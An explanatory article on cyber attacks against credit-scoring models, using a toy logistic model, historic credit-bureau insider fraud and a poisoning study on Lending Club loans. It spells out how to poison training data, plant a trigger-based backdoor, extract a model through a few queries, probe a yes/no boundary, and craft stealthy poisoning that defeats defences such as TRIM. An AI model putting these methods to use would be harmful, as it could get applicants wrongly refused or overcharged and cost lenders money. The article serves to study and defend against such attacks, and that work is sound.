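# Cyber attacks on AI systems and the people they decide about: the case of credit scoring

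## How a lender's model decides, and where an attacker can change the decision

Credit scoring means estimating, from records of past borrowing, how likely a person is to fail to repay a loan. Lenders use the estimate to decide who gets a mortgage, car loan or credit card, and often at what interest rate. The computer program that produces the estimate is usually fitted to past loans, and is increasingly a machine-learning model.

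An attacker who alters a lender's program, or the data that goes into it, can get a stranger refused a loan, overcharged for one, or approved for one the stranger can't repay. The stranger sees only a routine letter from the lender.

### From a credit record to a decision

Take one application. Ana asks for a loan, and the lender requests her file from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts and payments and sells reports and scores to lenders. The file lists her accounts, their limits and balances, and any payments she missed. The lender's software boils the file down to features, the items of information that the credit-scoring model actually uses. In a deliberately tiny model there are two: u, the share of her credit limit that Ana is using, and m, the number of payments she has missed. The model combines them like this:

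log-odds of default = −3 + 2u + 0.5m

The odds of default are the chance that a borrower defaults divided by the chance that the borrower repays, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). With these weights, each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.5, about 1.65, and going from an unused credit card to one at its limit multiplies them by e^2, about 7.4.

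Ana uses 30% of her limit and has never missed a payment. Her log-odds are −3 + 0.6 = −2.4, which makes her default probability 8.3%. The lender refuses anyone above a cut-off of 10%, so Ana gets the loan. Ben has never missed a payment either, but he uses 50% of his limit. His log-odds are −2 and his default probability is 11.9%, so the lender refuses him. Among people with no missed payments, the lender approves those who use less than about 40% of their limit.

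Ben will then want to know why. The lender uses the model to identify the reason, which is that he is using too much of his available credit. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, some applicants in the United States, mainly those applying for mortgages, also have a right to learn their score and the key factors that lowered it.

Real models are bigger and have more owners. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that coordinates the world's financial regulators, describes banks that use decision trees and neural networks for credit scoring. Some banks build the models themselves and others buy them, and the models may run on the bank's own machines or in an outside cloud. Several banks combine these models with "alternative data", such as cash flow, to approve or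 decline credit cards and car loans. An attacker might get in through any of these suppliers or connections.

### How past loans become the next model

The numbers −3, 2 and 0.5 come from old loans. Each finished loan gives the lender one training example, made up of the borrower's features on the day of the application and a label, repaid or defaulted. A fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the model's estimates agree best with the labels. Lenders refit the model as newer loans finish, so this year's decisions affect a later year's model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, points out that the procedure does not check its data. It therefore fits the weights to false labels in the same way as to true ones.

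This loop gives the lender labels only for applicants it approves, because it never sees whether those it refused would have repaid. If an attack makes the lender approve people it should have refused, defaults accumulate and someone notices the losses. But if an attack makes it refuse people like Ana, nobody observes that she would have repaid, so the harm to her can go unnoticed. A fall in the approval rate might reveal the attack, but only if the fall is large.

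Refitting also lets an attacker work gradually. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which the attacker added a few malicious examples to every round of retraining. The model misclassified 0.21% of cases after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The first two rates would pass for noise almost anywhere. The experiment used artificial data with two dimensions, so a real lender should not expect the same figures. But routine monitoring is bad at catching an attack that has little effect for many rounds and then suddenly has a large one.

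### Four kinds of attack, and one that needs no AI

*Poisoning* means adding or changing training data so that the model fitted to it behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose false loans in the training data push the weight on u from 2 to 3. Ana's default probability then rises to 10.9% and the lender refuses her, even though the attacker never touched her file and may never have heard of her. FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, says attackers can poison a model by changing labels, exploiting systems that keep learning from new data without checking it, or compromising outside feeds such as credit references. An outsider with no access to any database could also take out real loans and default on them, which would be expensive but would produce training examples with true labels.

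A *backdoor* is a hidden rule in a model that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoor might lower the log-odds of default by 3 when an applicant requests exactly 7,413 dollars. If Ben requests that amount, his predicted probability of default drops from 11.9% to 0.7%. Applicants who request any other amount get the normal result, so testing the model on ordinary applications wouldn't reveal the backdoor. An extra term would stand out in a formula with two features, but not in a neural network with thousands of weights.

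In *input manipulation*, which the research literature calls evasion, an attacker alters the application but not the model. Ben, or a broker acting for him, makes his u look like 0.35 instead of 0.5, perhaps by moving a balance for a few days. The model then computes 9.1% and the lender approves him.

*Deployment tampering* means changing the model file, the code that computes the features, the data feed or the cut-off after training. If the attacker lowers the cut-off from 10% to 8%, the lender refuses Ana even though every figure about her is correct and the model is working as designed.

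An attacker can also add false information to the credit record, a method that predates machine learning. Insiders at the companies that hold the records are well placed to do this. One invented missed payment takes Ana to 13.0%.

| What the attacker changes | Applicant | Default probability | Cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ana | 8.3% | 10% | Approved |
| Ana's record: one false missed payment | Ana | 13.0% | 10% | Refused |
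| Training data: weight on u becomes 3 | Ana | 10.9% | 10% | Refused |
| Cut-off | Ana | 8.3% | 8% | Refused |
| Nothing | Ben | 11.9% | 10% | Refused |
| Ben's application: u shown as 0.35 | Ben | 9.1% | 10% | Approved |

Ana loses her loan in three of these rows, but only the false missed payment affects her alone. The poisoned weight lowers the highest u the lender accepts from people with a clean payment record from about 0.40 to about 0.27, so the lender now refuses everyone in between. The lower cut-off reduces the same limit to about 0.28, which affects nearly the same people. After the poisoning, the model's estimates are too high, and comparing them with actual defaults could eventually expose the attack. After the change of cut-off, the estimates are still right, so an auditor who examines only the model will pass it.

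### How NIST sorts the attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard classification of attacks. The current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first divides them by what the attacker wants to break.

An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce outputs the attacker has chosen. Ben's massaged application and a backdoor are both examples. An attack on *availability* stops people from getting timely and reliable service. Poisoning that spoils the model for everyone belongs here, because a lender can't use a model that ranks applicants at random. An attack on *confidentiality* extracts secret information, such as the contents of the training data or the workings of the model. The taxonomy lists this class under "privacy", the more usual word in machine-learning research. *In data we trust?*, a Bank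 for International Settlements paper (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), explains that data-protection rules use the same three ideas to define data security.

These classes of attack overlap in practice. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers often copy a model to prepare for another attack, since they can use the copy to work out at leisure which inputs will fool the original.

Poisoning that degrades the whole model usually shows up in standard performance measures such as the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters above repayers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.60, someone will ask why. Poisoning aimed at a small set of people barely changes the AUC, and the taxonomy calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". A lender is therefore more likely to catch poisoning that hurts its whole business than poisoning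 that harms a few applicants.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls: training data, labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at the time of use, or only the ability to send queries. A backdoor planted through data is unusually demanding because the attacker must control the training data and later the application. Control of the source code can replace control of the training data, particularly where a lender outsources training.

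The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves conventional break-ins to other cybersecurity taxonomies. Planting a false entry at a credit bureau and changing a lender's cut-off are mostly conventional break-ins. A lender that used the taxonomy as its full checklist would therefore miss two of the three ways an attacker could get Ana refused, probably the two that are cheaper to carry out.

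### What attackers know and what they want

A "white-box" attacker knows the model, its weights and its training data. This might be an employee of the lender or the model's supplier, or a hacker who has already copied everything. A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A "gray-box" attacker has partial knowledge, and the taxonomy singles out finance as a field where it helps a lot to know which features the model uses. In lending, attackers can easily learn about these features because refusal letters mention them.

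How much an attacker can learn from queries alone depends on what the model returns. If the tiny model sits behind a website that displays the default probability, an attacker can steal it with three made-up applicants. The site shows 4.7% for u = 0 and m = 0, 26.9% for u = 1 and m = 0, and 7.6% for u = 0 and m = 1. Converted back to log-odds, these are about −3, −1 and −2.5. The first is the model's constant term, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights on u and m, 2 and 0.5.

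If the lender answers only yes or no, the attacker has to find the boundary by trial and error. The lender approves 0.3 and refuses 0.5. The attacker tries 0.4 (approved, at 9.98%), then 0.45 (refused), and after four applications knows the boundary to within 0.05. Larger models need more tries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries. That many are easy to send to an online image classifier, but much harder to send to a bank that requires a name, an address and a credit check each time. Automated quotes that don't require a full application make the attack much easier.

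An attacker's most obvious motive is to get a loan they don't intend to repay. Raff, Benaroch and Farris observe in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that a lender can often recover money from an ordinary borrower it approved by mistake, whereas a fraudster will have moved the money to an uncooperative jurisdiction. They think approving a fraudster could therefore cost the lender orders of magnitude more than mistakenly approving an ordinary borrower.

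A saboteur wants to harm the lender, and could do so by making the model perform worse or appear to discriminate. Raff and colleagues mention loan systems that an attacker could force to behave in "apparently discriminatory ways". An extortionist can threaten to do either unless the lender pays, or can lock the lender's systems and demand payment to unlock them. Other attackers may want to hurt a particular person, or a group that shares a neighbourhood or an income bracket. These attackers want Ana to be refused, while for the others her refusal is a side effect they may not even think about.

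### What happens to the applicant

The most obvious harm is wrongful refusal, where the lender rejects someone it would have accepted if nobody had altered the system. But many lenders charge marginal applicants more instead of refusing them. For a one-year loan, if we assume that a defaulter repays nothing and ignore the lender's own costs, the lender's break-even interest rate equals the odds of default. For Ana, that rate is 9.1%. The false missed payment on her record raises it to 15.0%, which adds about 590 dollars in interest on a 10,000-dollar loan. She may well pay it without suspecting anything, because she still got her loan.

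Wrongful approval often doesn't help the borrower. Showing Ben's u as 0.35 doesn't improve his finances, so his real default probability is still 11.9%. If he defaults, he will owe the debt, face collectors and have a damaged credit record. If a broker altered the application to earn a commission, Ben may not know what the broker told the lender.

False reasons do further harm because applicants rely on a lender's reasons to decide what to do next. After the falsified record, the lender tells Ana that she missed a payment. She didn't, and she can check her file and dispute the error. After the poisoning, the lender tells her that she uses too much of her credit limit. She does use 30% of it, so she finds nothing to dispute and may pay down a balance that was never a problem. The lender would give the same reason after the change of cut-off. The Financial Stability Board warns that customers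 may be unable to challenge a decision or seek redress if they haven't been properly told what part AI played in it. Ana would be worse off, because the lender doesn't know what happened either.

Finally, an attack may leave an applicant with no decision at all, because banks that suspect an intrusion shut systems down. In PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2 December 2026), Daniele Tonella, ING's chief technology officer, describes a policy of turning systems off at the first sign of something wrong, on the view that an intrusion is always worse than a few hours without service. That is surely right for the bank, but even a few hours may be too long for an applicant who has to complete a house purchase that afternoon, and a shutdown after a serious attack can last much longer.

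### What is known of real attacks

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which an attacker poisoned a credit-scoring model.

Real poisoning attacks have happened outside credit scoring. Vassilev and colleagues give three examples: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016; Google's Gmail spam filter, to which attackers sent millions of emails in the hope of retraining it; and the malware-checking service VirusTotal, to which someone submitted altered variants of a ransomware family so that it would misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent in, whereas credit models learn from finished loans, which take longer and cost more to fake.

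Raff and colleagues searched for cases more systematically. They started with the case studies in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, and added well-known papers that describe their attacks as practical. They excluded cases with no independent details and cases that people had carried out by hand, such as Tay. None of the eight remaining cases involved an attacker with partial or no inside knowledge poisoning a model.

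The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, has an entry on credit scores, *Schufa Credit Scoring in Germany Reported for Unreliable and Imbalanced Scores*, but it concerns the quality of a German credit bureau's scoring and involves no attacker. Supervisors describe data poisoning as something that could happen. The Financial Stability Board lists it as a threat alongside evasion and model extraction but cites no case from a lender. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, counts it among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

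There is some evidence that data poisoning is sold as a service. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), a machine-written summary in its incident monitor, describes a covert trade in corrupting the data of large language models, not credit models.

Input manipulation is better documented, though the well-documented cases closest to credit scoring involve identity checks. In the second half of 2020, the US verification company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition and fraudulently claim unemployment benefits. Many used masks or deepfakes. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that were deliberately deceptive. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seemed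 to have used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

The forecasts for banks come from people with products or services to sell or budgets to defend. Kommersant's *Интеллекту тесно в банках* (2026), a January survey of Russian security firms and banks by the Moscow business daily, collected several for the year ahead. The firm Kross Technologies expected AI systems to be the main or an additional route in 5–7% of attacks on large lenders. Another firm, Spikatel, said 5–10%, and Dmitry Nikishov, who runs information security at the bank Dom.RF, said up to 10% of targeted attacks. These figures cover all AI systems, including chatbots and voice assistants, so they give no separate estimate for credit scoring. The article doesn't explain how any of the figures were calculated.

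Experts quoted in the same article, however, don't expect mass attacks on AI systems yet. Darya Lavrova, an analyst at the security company Positive Technologies, said such attacks take several stages and a lot of skill and time, while tricking employees, planting malware and exploiting ordinary software flaws still work and take less effort. A security vendor gains little by playing down a threat, which is a reason to give this assessment more weight than the percentages.

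It also agrees with Raff and colleagues, who argue that anyone with enough access to poison a model usually has an easier way to the same end. In their medical example, subtly altering a scan so that a model misreads it takes far more work than altering the patient's record. The lending equivalent of altering the record is adding a false missed payment to an applicant's credit file. Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning at roughly zero for a typical company, and say this is their own judgment. Their argument seems the best available explanation for the lack of reported cases. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. No evidence supports this, but the lack of reports does little to rule it out.

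Raff and colleagues also count only the company's losses. They compare the cost of hardening a model with the losses that attacks would cause, and advise most firms against hardening. If every error counts equally, a firm whose model is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its predictions should switch to a hardened model only if that model is at least 94.05% accurate. When the lender refuses Ana, this calculation includes the small amount of interest the lender loses but not whatever Ana loses.

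## Falsified credit records

Between August 1974 and March 1975, a file clerk at TRW Credit Data in Anaheim, California, changed people's credit records for 50 dollars each. The company was then the largest consumer credit bureau in the United States, with files on about 50 million people. Lenders applied their usual rules to the false records and approved people they would otherwise have refused.

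### The clerk at TRW

The details come from a September 1976 newspaper report that TRW later gave to Alaska's legislators, who kept it in the same file as the Alaska Department of Law's *Fiscal Note* (1984). A federal grand jury had indicted six men. According to the indictment, the ringleader recruited the clerk and hired the other five men to find people with poor credit records, who paid up to 1,500 dollars each. The clerk deleted missed payments, bankruptcies and other unfavourable entries, and sometimes added a good history. The authorities thought as many as 130 people had bought the service. The buyers used their improved records to get bank loans, credit cards and store credit, and many defaulted. The unpaid bills may have totalled millions of dollars.

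A Los Angeles federal court convicted four men of conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Crime* (1979), a manual for prosecutors. The ringleader got five years' probation, a $3,000 fine and 60 days in jail, which he could serve on weekends. The others got 40 days in jail, the same probation and a $1,000 fine. The manual also lists a similar case in Washington, D.C., in which three people pleaded guilty.

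If the clerk changed one record for each of 130 buyers, she earned 6,500 dollars in all. That is a low price for changing what lenders across the country believed about those buyers, and it fits Raff and colleagues' view that attackers have easier options than poisoning a model.

The method was also typical of its time. *Computer Abuse Perpetrators and Vulnerabilities of Computer Systems* (Parker, 1975) traced 147 of 375 reported cases to poor control over how staff handled data going into and out of computers. Donn Parker, who collected these cases at the Stanford Research Institute, said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Computer Crime* that the offender could be anyone from a clerk who only fills in data forms to a systems programmer.

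### Bribes at more than one bureau

In a later and larger scheme, federal prosecutors said, a credit-repair firm in Riverside, California, spent about a year from February 2001 bribing credit bureau employees to remove damaging entries from clients' files. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fraud at Credit Bureaus Alleged*, the prosecutors said insiders had falsified files at all three big American bureaus, TransUnion, Equifax and Experian, although the indictment named no Equifax employee. More than 50 businesses lost over $6 million when the clients defaulted. An Experian employee in Dallas, who took $300 to $500 a week, pleaded guilty and went to prison for more than three years.

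The TransUnion insider, Marcus Betts, was even better placed to falsify records. The appeals judge Kleinfeld explained that Betts led the unit that decided disputes, where people complain that negative entries on their records are wrong. Removing such entries was his job, so a removal he had sold looked like any other. Betts falsified 654 credit histories and cost lenders about a million dollars, according to Prison Legal News' *Restitution Decisions Nondelegable Alcohol Consumption Supervision Condition Invalid*. The court ordered him to repay $967,340.

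All these insiders made records look better, presumably because people will pay for that. The same access would have let them add a missed payment to a stranger's file, and one missed payment was enough to get Ana refused. California's computer crime law covers false information that wrongly damages a credit rating as well as false information that enhances one.

### Reading a record without changing it

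TRW's best-known security failure, by contrast, was an attack on confidentiality in the terms of the NIST taxonomy. In June 1984 the *New York Times* reported that a stolen password had exposed the credit histories of more than 90 million people. According to *Nervous System*, an account of the case by the consultancy BRG, the password came from a Sears store in Sacramento, where staff used it to check customers' histories, and ended up on an electronic bulletin board. Looking up Ana's file invades her privacy but doesn't change her default probability.

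Private detectives did the same thing for business. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Sentenced for Illegally Tapping TRW Credit Files* reports that three executives of one detective firm pleaded no contest after they used TRW passwords to run hundreds of credit checks for clients. In a separate 1982 case, police said two detective agencies had been using other companies' access codes for ten years before TRW's surveillance system detected them.

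Stolen access could also let outsiders alter records. In papers it sent to Alaska's legislators, TRW (1984) described a ring in which one member supplied a password and another used it to retrieve hundreds of credit reports. He then turned bad records into good ones through "a relocation and file merge system", for about 600 dollars each. TRW didn't explain the method, but presumably he reported a change of address that made the computer join a customer's file to someone else's. In the same papers, TRW also assured the legislators that it had controls to prevent or isolate this kind of manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the example.

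### True reports of fraudulent loans

Reading a file can also lead to false records later, through identity fraud. A 1981 newsletter article that TRW included in its papers describes a suspected gang in southern California that sold good credit ratings. Each buyer got details, including the social security, bank account and driver's licence numbers, of someone with the same name and a better credit history, and applied for credit as that person.

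Suppose a buyer does this to Ana. The lender approves the loan, the buyer doesn't repay it, and the lender tells the bureau that Ana has defaulted. Ana's credit record is now false, even though nobody broke into the bureau's database or bribed its staff. The loan exists and the payments are overdue. Only the borrower's name is wrong, and the bureau can't tell that from the lender's report.

In *Keeping a Computer's Secrets*, William Tener, who was in charge of preventing unauthorised access to TRW's files, told Granelli that criminals would flood the market with applications in a victim's name. It then took about a month to straighten out the record, he said. TRW had to explain to lenders why the debts weren't the victim's, which some lenders found hard to understand.

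A company that reports to the bureaus can also invent the loan itself. In the same case as the Riverside firm, prosecutors charged two people in New Jersey with using legitimate financial firms to report phony loans and payments that raised customers' scores. Tener said that in the mid-1970s a bureau would create a file from almost any data someone submitted, without knowing whether the data was legitimate.

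Finally, someone can forge the lender's copy of a credit report without changing the bureau's record. Credit Union Journal's *The CU Journal Daily* reports on an indictment accusing executives at two Denver car dealerships of forging customers' credit reports to obtain more than $400,000 from two credit unions. They allegedly deleted bad credit lines, added good ones and raised the scores, then bribed an employee of a loan intermediary to forward the loan packets.

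The demand for better scores also lets swindlers take a fee and change nothing. A customer can't easily check what a seller with "inside contacts" has done, and one who knowingly paid to have a record falsified has good reason not to call the police. Some customers may not realise what they are buying. The prosecutor in the Riverside case said only that some beneficiaries knew their scores were improperly inflated.

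### What a false record does later

A false record leads the lender to misjudge the person it describes, and it can also affect other people once the lender refits its model.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers with exactly Ana's features, and 83 of them defaulted, which matches her default probability of 8.3%. Now add 44 borrowers whose records match hers only because they paid an insider to delete their missed payments, and suppose half of them default. The group's default rate rises to 10.1%. If the lender refits its model and the estimate for Ana follows that rate, she is over the 10% cut-off and the lender refuses her. If identity thieves took out the added loans instead and repaid none of them, 19 loans would be enough to put her over the cut-off, unless the lender recognised the fraud and removed them from the training data.

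The documented insider schemes were probably too small to distort a scoring model trained on the falsified records. The 130 buyers in the TRW scheme were about one in 385,000 of the people on file, and the later ring's clients spread their defaults over more than 50 businesses. A small lender that attracted many such customers could still end up with a distorted model. Correcting the bureau's file wouldn't necessarily fix that model, because the lender trains it on the features saved on the day of the application.

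Fabricated negative entries in a credit record do most of their harm immediately, when a lender uses them to decide on an application. If the lender refuses an applicant because of an invented missed payment, there is no loan and so no repayment outcome to train later models on. If the lender instead charges her more and she repays, the next model trained on that data will give missed payments slightly too little weight.

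### Which safeguards would have worked

| Case | What was false | Likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRW clerk | Entries in the bureau's database | Second approver; comparison with lenders' own records | Alerts and disputes |
| Betts at TransUnion | Entries in the bureau's database | Comparison with lenders' own records | Approval within his unit; disputes |
| Phony loans from New Jersey | The reports sent to the bureaus | Audit of the firms that sent them | Bureau's change log; comparison across bureaus |
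| Loan in a stranger's name | The borrower's identity | Alert to the real person | Change log; comparison across bureaus |
| Reports forged in Denver | The lender's copy | Lender gets the report directly from the bureau | Any check inside the bureau |

*Separation of duties* means that one employee proposes a change and another has to approve it. Parker listed this among the controls that companies often lacked. It would have forced the TRW ring to bribe a second employee, who might have reported the scheme. In Betts's case, an approver who worked under him would have been little use, so the second person has to come from outside the unit.

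A *log that nobody can rewrite* keeps a permanent list of who changed what. Each entry can have a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before, so that altering an old entry makes every later fingerprint wrong. Such a log would have given investigators in the TRW case, who spent about a year and a half gathering evidence, a list of every file the clerk had changed, though it wouldn't have stopped her from changing them.

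Someone also has to review the log. Experian said its own monitoring picked up anomalies in the Dallas employee's work, and that this showed the industry's security was sound. The case does show that monitoring can catch an insider who passed a rigorous screening. But Experian caught her in early 2002, about a year after the scheme began, and its success isn't evidence of how well the other bureaus monitored their staff.

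The most useful check on an insider is probably to compare the bureau's file with the lender's. In the 1980s most lenders sent TRW a monthly tape copied from their billing records. If a bureau clerk deletes a missed payment, it is still in the lender's books, which the clerk can't change. A regular comparison would have exposed both the TRW clerk and Betts, provided someone outside their control investigated the differences. It would not catch a firm that reports invented loans, because the firm can invent matching books.

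*Comparison across bureaus* works when an insider has altered only one file. If a bankruptcy appears at two bureaus but not the third, the discrepancy is worth questioning. The comparison fails if the same client's record has been cleaned everywhere, as a ring with access to all three bureaus could do in the Riverside case. It also does not help an identity-fraud victim if the lender has sent the same report to every bureau.

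*Alerts* help only if the consumer isn't complicit in the fraud. The 130 buyers in the TRW case would have had no reason to report an alert that their records had improved, because they had paid for the change. An alert about a new loan application is the best protection for a victim of identity theft, who knows at once that the application is false. But a thief who can change the address on the file, as the file-merge ring may have done, could redirect the alert.

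Disputes don't catch false improvements, because the person whose record improved won't complain. They work better against a false bad mark. When a consumer disputed an item, the credit bureau TRW asked the company that had supplied it to verify it, and deleted the item if the company couldn't. This should remove a missed payment invented by a clerk. It may well leave a thief's loan in place, because the lender's books show a loan in the victim's name. A 1991 federal court order in *FTC v. TRW Inc.* (N.D. Tex.) required TRW to accept the consumer's version if the consumer produced documents from the source confirming the error, unless TRW had good reason to doubt that they were authentic. For a victim of identity fraud, the source is the lender, so the victim must first persuade the lender that someone else borrowed the money.

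## An experiment in poisoning a loan-pricing model

False loans in a training set can mislead a lender about everybody, because the lender fits its model to all the records at once, whereas a false entry in a credit file misleads lenders about one person. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of how much damage an attacker can do to linear regression, a simple kind of predictive model, by adding false training data. One of the study's three datasets came from Lending Club, a US online lending platform, and the model predicted the interest rate on each loan. The study is old for this field, but researchers still test new attacks and defences on the same loans.

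### What one false loan does

Suppose a lender has accurate records of five past loans. The borrowers' risk scores were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, from safest to riskiest, and their interest rates were 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13%. The lender's software fits the straight line with the smallest mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the line and the actual rates. Here that line is rate = 5 + 2x, where x is the risk score, and it passes through all five points.

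Now an attacker adds a false loan with a risk of 4 and a rate of 5%. No line passes through all six points, and the best fit is 6 + x. The safest borrower now pays 6% instead of 5%. The three riskiest borrowers pay too little, and the riskiest of them pays 10% instead of 13%.

A false loan distorts the model more at the end of the risk scale than in the middle. If the attacker puts it in the middle, at a risk of 2 and a rate of 13%, the line shifts up slightly, to 5.67 + 2x, and its mean squared error on the five honest loans is 0.44. A false loan at the end of the scale tilts the line, and the error is 3.

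A false loan with a risk of 0 and a rate of 13% also gives an error of exactly 3. But it produces the line 8 + x, so the safest borrower pays 8%. The two attacks are equally bad by the standard measure, although one costs that borrower three times as much extra interest as the other. The experimental results all use that measure, so they don't show such differences.

### How the attacker chooses the worst loans

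With many false loans and dozens of features, nobody can find the worst combination by eye. Jagielski and colleagues treat it as a problem with two levels, one inside the other:

choose P to maximise E(V, w*), where w* is the w that minimises E(H + P, w)

H is the set of honest loans, P the set of false ones, w the model's weights and E the error. V is a set of clean loans on which the attacker measures the damage. In the inner problem, the lender refits the model as usual, on the honest and false loans together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the false loans that give the refitted model the largest error on V.

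Every change to a false loan also changes the refitted model, so the attack works in small steps. It first copies some real records at random and replaces each interest rate with a false one, usually the opposite extreme. It then finds the small change to a record that would increase the error most, makes that change, refits the model and moves on to the next record, until the error stops rising. Earlier attacks, designed for yes-or-no labels, kept the label of each false record fixed. Jagielski and colleagues could adjust the label, in this case the interest rate, as well as the borrower's features.

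The experiment also included a faster attack that doesn't need the training data or the fitting method. The attacker invents borrowers with roughly the same averages and correlations as the real ones, sets each feature to its minimum or maximum, and gets the model's prediction for each borrower. The attacker then records the minimum or maximum interest rate, whichever is further from the prediction. On the loan data this took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 160 seconds for the full search.

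### The results for loans

Jagielski and colleagues used three datasets, covering loans, house prices and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The loan file, from Lending Club, held 887,383 records, but they used only 1,400 of them to match the size of the house-price dataset, the smallest of the three. They split the records into equal thirds for training, validation and testing, and averaged the results over five runs. The poisoning rate, the attacker's share of the training data, went from 4% to 20% in steps of four percentage points, and at 20% there was one false loan for every four genuine ones.

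The researchers rescaled interest rates so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1. For LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets unimportant weights to zero, an older attack they had adapted produced a mean squared error of 0.027 on the loans at a 20% poisoning rate. Their best search-based attack produced 0.0376. The square roots are 0.16 and 0.19, so if interest rates spanned 20 percentage points, the model's typical error would be about 3.3 points under the old attack and 3.9 under the new one.

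The new attack had a much larger effect on house-price predictions, where it raised the error from 0.054 to 0.369, nearly seven times the older attack's figure, compared with 1.4 times for loans. The likely reason, according to Jagielski and colleagues, is that the loan data don't follow a straight line well. The model's error was already high before the attack, and the honest loans were so scattered that a false one could not lie much further from the line than they did. The five loans in the small example lie exactly on a line, which is the best case for the attacker.

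Keeping the training data secret did not reduce the damage. In the partial-knowledge version of the experiment, the attacker knew the features and the fitting method but had to design the false loans using a substitute set of records. Those loans did 3% more damage to LASSO than loans designed using the real training data, and 10% more to ridge regression, which shrinks all weights towards zero. These increases may well be due to chance.

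The experiment shows less about borrowers than its title might suggest. The model's features include how much of the loan the borrower has paid off, which no lender knows when it sets the rate, so the experiment doesn't simulate pricing new applications. Jagielski and colleagues work out what errors would mean for people only in the warfarin data, and don't count how many borrowers would be overcharged. The higher poisoning rates are also hard to imagine at a real lender, since one with 100,000 genuine loan records would have to take in 25,000 false ones to reach 20%.

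### TRIM, and what it must know in advance

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which relies on false loans fitting the model badly. In the small example, the false loan lies 5 points away from the line 6 + x, and the genuine loans lie at most 3 points away. TRIM drops the false loan, refits the line, and recovers 5 + 2x.

TRIM starts with a random subset as large as the honest part of the data and fits a model to it. It then picks the same number of records with the smallest errors from the whole set and refits the model to those, repeating until the error stops changing. For ridge regression and LASSO, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's on all three real datasets. Older methods for handling outliers were much less reliable. On house prices, Huber regression, which reduces the influence of large errors, had more than three times the error of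 the undefended ridge model.

TRIM also comes with a mathematical bound on the model's error. Let a be the number of false records divided by the number of honest ones. For ordinary linear regression, the error on at least a share 1 − a of the honest records is at most 1/(1 − a) times the clean model's error. With one false loan for every four honest ones, a is 0.25, so the error can rise by at most a third on at least three quarters of the honest loans. The bound doesn't cover the remaining quarter, which could easily be loans to borrowers with unusual histories, since those loans fit badly and TRIM is likely to drop them.

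The bound also assumes that TRIM finds the best subset, which it may not. In the small example, if the random start leaves out the honest loan at risk 4, TRIM stops at once. It keeps the false loan and fits the line 6.6 + 0.4x, which is worse than having no defence. A lender can avoid this here by trying several starts and keeping the fit with the smallest error.

A harder problem is that someone must tell TRIM how many records are false. Suppose the attacker adds the same false loan twice and the lender tells TRIM to drop one record. The subset with the smallest error then leaves out the genuine loan at risk 4, and every borrower pays 7%.

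| Training data and defence | Fitted line | Safest pays | Riskiest pays | Error on the honest loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest loans | 5 + 2x | 5% | 13% | 0 |
| One false loan, no defence | 6 + x | 6% | 10% | 3 |
| One false loan, TRIM drops one (good start) | 5 + 2x | 5% | 13% | 0 |
| Two false loans, no defence | 6.45 + 0.55x | 6.5% | 8.6% | 6.3 |
| Two false loans, TRIM drops one | 7 | 7% | 7% | 12 |

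### Attacks designed to survive data cleaning

An attacker who expects the lender to clean its data can use less conspicuous loans. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, add the risk of detection to the attacker's side of the two-level problem. The attacker now maximises

s × damage − (1 − s) × risk of detection

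With s = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and with s = 0.1 the attacker cares mostly about avoiding it. A cautious attacker puts the false loans near the edge of the band where honest loans usually fall.

They tested this on Lending Club data and three other datasets. Each hidden loan does less damage than a conspicuous one, so the attacker needs more of them. But against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences they tried, including TRIM and Huber regression, left the model worse than no defence. In one of their synthetic examples, this happened because TRIM rejected several honest points and none of the false ones. The attacker knew the training data and the model, which is a generous assumption, but did not know which defence was in use.

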